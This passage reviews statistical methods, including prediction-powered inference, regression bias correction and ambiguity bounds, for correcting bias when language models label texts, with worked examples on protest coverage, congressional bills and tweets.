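Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, has the same core and comes from statistics and machine learning. Its uses include proteomics, astronomy and census analysis, and it too makes no assumptions about the model that produced the predictions. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives the formula for a mean:

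estimate = average prediction on the unlabeled data + average of (true value − prediction) on the labeled data

For Outlet B, this is about 15.4% − 5.4% = 10%. With a simple random sample and the raw model labels, the two methods involve nearly the same arithmetic.

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. For a share, this happens when the errors vary more than the expert labels do. If 10% of articles are protests, a model that mislabels more than 10% of articles adds noise, so even 88% accuracy is too low. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter λ to handle this:

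estimate = expert average in the sample + λ × (model average in the archive − model average in the sample)

At λ = 1 the estimator applies the full correction, and at λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. The method chooses λ from the data, so even with a useless model, the estimate should be almost as precise as one from the expert labels alone.

Two extensions use more of the available information. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers cases where researchers must also use the labeled texts to train the model. It gives narrower confidence intervals than setting aside some of the labels for training. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the probability a language model assigns to each category, instead of only the most likely label. These probabilities can make the corrected regression more precise even if they don't match human judgments exactly.

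### Correcting a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain the correction in terms familiar to economists. When the label is the outcome in a linear regression, the bias in each coefficient equals the coefficient from a regression of the model's error (model label minus expert label) on the same variables. The researcher therefore runs one regression on the model's labels, another on the errors in the expert sample, and subtracts:

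corrected coefficient = coefficient from model labels − coefficient from model errors

In the two-outlet archive, the first regression gives a gap of 5.4 points and the second gives 5.4 on average. The paper's formula has a plus sign, but its instructions are to subtract. This subtraction doesn't apply if the label is an explanatory variable, because the bias then has a more complicated form.

Ludwig and colleagues reject attempts to correct the estimate without any expert labels. Using labels from one prompt to correct labels from another would require their errors to be independent, but errors are not independent across prompts or models.

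Correction also limits the harm from trying many prompts until one gives a preferred result, because every corrected analysis estimates the same quantity, the coefficient that expert labels for the whole archive would give. The estimates still differ by chance, so a researcher can still select among them to some extent. Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using the expert sample to choose the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias. As with any prompt search, the researcher then needs a separate set of expert labels for the correction, which will otherwise probably be too small.

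### How many expert labels the tests used

Ludwig and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted into 20 policy topics. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic depended on traits such as its sponsor's party. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, trait, prompt and model, with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini. The correction removed most of the substantial bias found in most setups, leaving estimates that were close to unbiased, with 95% intervals that contained the benchmark about 95% of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

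Egami and colleagues ran a similar test on congressional bills, then estimated the prevalence of categories in 17 other datasets, using 100 expert labels for each. The table shows four of these datasets. Typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias without correction | Uncorrected 95% intervals that contain the true share | Typical error, expert labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
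|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 points | 67% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 points | 0% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 points | 17% | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

The corrected intervals contained the true share 94% to 96% of the time in all four datasets. The correction removed the bias even when the model mislabeled most texts, but the labels from such a model added almost no information beyond the expert labels. On misinformation, the model's labels added as much information as roughly 35 extra expert labels, and on toxicity, as much as about four. These datasets had only about 500 texts each, so the expert sample covered a fifth of the texts.

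A sample of 100 to 250 texts was therefore enough to remove the bias in these tests. The number a given study needs depends on how small a difference the researcher needs to detect. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many expert labels, and with a corrected interval of ±2.8 points, a researcher can't tell whether two outlets differ by two points.

### When correction costs precision

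Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied the correction to the congressional tweets, where every generative model had reversed the difference in incivility between the parties. They simulated a researcher who hand-labels 10% or 20% of the tweets. The corrected coefficients were within about two percentage points of the result from hand-labeling every tweet, even for the weakest setup, GPT-5.5-mini without examples. The table gives the width of the 95% interval.

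| Labels | Width of interval for the party difference |
|---|---|
| 10% hand-labeled, corrected labels from the worst model | 46 points |
| 10% hand-labeled, corrected labels from the best generative model | 30 points |
| 10% hand-labeled, no model | 25 points |
| All tweets hand-labeled | 8 points |

With any single generative model, the researcher would have done better to discard the model's labels and analyze only the hand-labeled tweets. Even the best model mislabeled 16% of civil tweets and 47% of uncivil ones, or about a fifth of all tweets. Only a little under a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, so the errors varied more than the hand labels themselves. *PPI++* addresses this situation. With raw model labels, the formula gives an interval about 20% wider than the one from hand labels alone. A fitted prediction or a smaller λ should have avoided most of the extra width.

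Combining models recovered much of the lost precision. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human label from the labels of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and used the resulting probabilities in the correction. With 10% of the data hand-labeled, this improved precision by 23% over the best single model, which made the interval about as wide as the one from hand labels alone. The gains were smaller on their other two datasets. They also fitted the weights on a separate, fully hand-labeled half of the data, which a researcher with a small budget would not have. They note that, with cross-fitting, one random sample can be used both to fit the weights and to correct the estimate, but the three weights will be less accurate when fitted to a small sample.

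Timoneda and Vallejo Vera conclude that needing a human sample every time calls the relevance of language models into question. For large archives, they instead propose hand-labeling a full training set, fine-tuning RoBERTa on it and then correcting RoBERTa's labels. They had to hand-label an average of 18.8% of the texts for the generative models to match the interval that RoBERTa gave with 10%, although RoBERTa had already been trained on a much larger hand-labeled set.

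Ludwig and colleagues' corrected estimates for the bills, by contrast, were always more precise on average than estimates from the human labels alone. The difference is probably due to the task, since a bill's description usually states its topic, whereas people and models disagree about which tweets are uncivil. Before labeling the whole archive, a researcher can find out whether correction will improve precision by comparing the variance of the model's errors with the variance of the expert labels in a pilot sample.

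### Whether experts are a safe reference

The correction moves an estimate toward what the experts would have found, so it also transfers the experts' mistakes. Suppose 10% of the articles in each of two outlets report protests, and a model labels them all correctly, but the expert misses a fifth of the protest articles in Outlet A. The corrected shares will average 8% for Outlet A and 10% for Outlet B. The correction has created a false two-point gap, and more expert labels will only make it look more certain.

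This possibility has become harder to dismiss as models have improved. Törnberg reported that GPT-4 correctly labeled political messages that supervised models had mislabeled because of implicit references, and argued that human coding is no longer an "unquestioned gold standard". The chapter *AI and Research Methods* reaches the same conclusion because models match or exceed people on some tasks. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, explain when misclassification matters and how to correct for it. By February 2026 they had a working paper called *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, which Nakamura and colleagues cite among works that question whether human labels should be treated as error-free.

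The opposing view is that human labels are the best available check on a model. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* found that GPT-4's labels diverged from human judgment on many tasks, even after prompt tuning, and calls human validation labels essential. Fang and colleagues accept that carefully built reference sets contain errors but still recommend them. In their example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had agreement above 0.85 on how specific students' goals were, which makes their labels hard to reject as a reference.

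Ludwig and colleagues' framework helps narrow the disagreement by requiring a measurement procedure that the researcher would be satisfied to use on every text if cost were no constraint. With only 250 texts to label, a team can afford a more careful procedure than one person's quick reading, such as having several specialists read each text separately and settle their differences, or looking up an official record. Doubts about ordinary human coders are therefore a reason to spend more on each reference label, but don't by themselves undermine the correction.

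Sometimes the concept is too vague or the text supports two readings, so no procedure would satisfy the researcher. A researcher could then define the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which makes the labels correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues advise against this. If 60% of model-prompt combinations gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, it would be unclear what anyone had learned, and the question would come up again with every new model.

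### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues object that the correction assumes one right label for every text. For texts that careful readers could label either way, they propose calculating the estimate both ways and reporting the range. For a share, the ambiguity-aware bounds are:

lower bound = share of clear protests

upper bound = share of clear protests + share of ambiguous texts

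If 8% of an outlet's articles are clearly protests and 4% are ambiguous, its protest share is between 8% and 12%.

Nobody can review a whole archive for ambiguity, so experts judge a random sample and disagreement among several models supplies a guess for every text. Nakamura and colleagues then apply the correction formula to the guesses:

corrected ambiguity = guess + (sampled / sampling probability) × (expert judgment − guess)

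The experts now only have to judge whether a second label is defensible for a disputed text, not which label is right. Calling a clear text ambiguous only widens the range, but overlooking an ambiguous one makes it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise experts to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading. An extended version of the method also corrects the models' errors on clear texts when the sample reveals them.

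They tried this on the climate-security study from their set of 14. That study argued that the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council gain from moving the subject there, while small island states may resist because they would lose influence over the agenda. Seven open-weight models labeled 4,525 passages from speeches, and the researchers reviewed a random 200, of which they judged 24 ambiguous. The study's definition requires a passage to describe an existential threat and suggest that the Security Council should act. One ambiguous passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't suggest that the Council should act.

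In a regression, each text has a weight that shows whether changing its label from 0 to 1 would raise or lower the coefficient. The lower bound is calculated by giving every ambiguous text the label that lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound by giving each the label that raises it. The uncorrected labels and design-based supervised learning both gave much narrower intervals than the bounds. A coefficient could change sign within the bounds.

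That result depends on the count of 24 ambiguous passages, and one researcher had a large influence on that count. All three researchers judged each passage, but the one who had written the codebook made the final decision on any passage that someone had called ambiguous or that they disagreed about.

The bounds are uninformative when the share of ambiguous texts is large relative to the difference under study. Suppose 8% of Outlet A's articles and 11% of Outlet B's clearly report protests, and another 4% of each outlet's articles are ambiguous. The protest share is then 8% to 12% for A and 11% to 15% for B, so B's share could be anywhere from 1 point lower to 7 points higher than A's. To rule out a lower share for B, the difference in clear protests would have to exceed A's share of ambiguous articles.

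These extremes are also too pessimistic for some studies. A gap of 7 points requires every ambiguous article to count as a protest in Outlet B and none to count in Outlet A. If the ambiguous articles in both outlets were about football crowds, any consistent rule would treat them alike, and the gap would be 3 points whether or not the rule counted them as protests. The full range is realistic only if the two outlets have different kinds of ambiguous articles, for example football crowds in one and supportive rallies in the other.

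The developers of design-based supervised learning proposed a narrower method in 2024. It repeatedly picks one of the available human labels for each text, recalculates the estimate and pools the results. Nakamura and colleagues consider this appropriate when each text has one correct label and the coders are unsure which it is. They argue that when two labels are both defensible, the pooled estimate depends on how many coders happened to favor each reading.

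They recommend revising the codebook as much as possible before calculating bounds. In the climate study, a rule on whether a passage must mention the Security Council would settle how to label the passage about humankind's survival, and each passage settled this way narrows the bounds.
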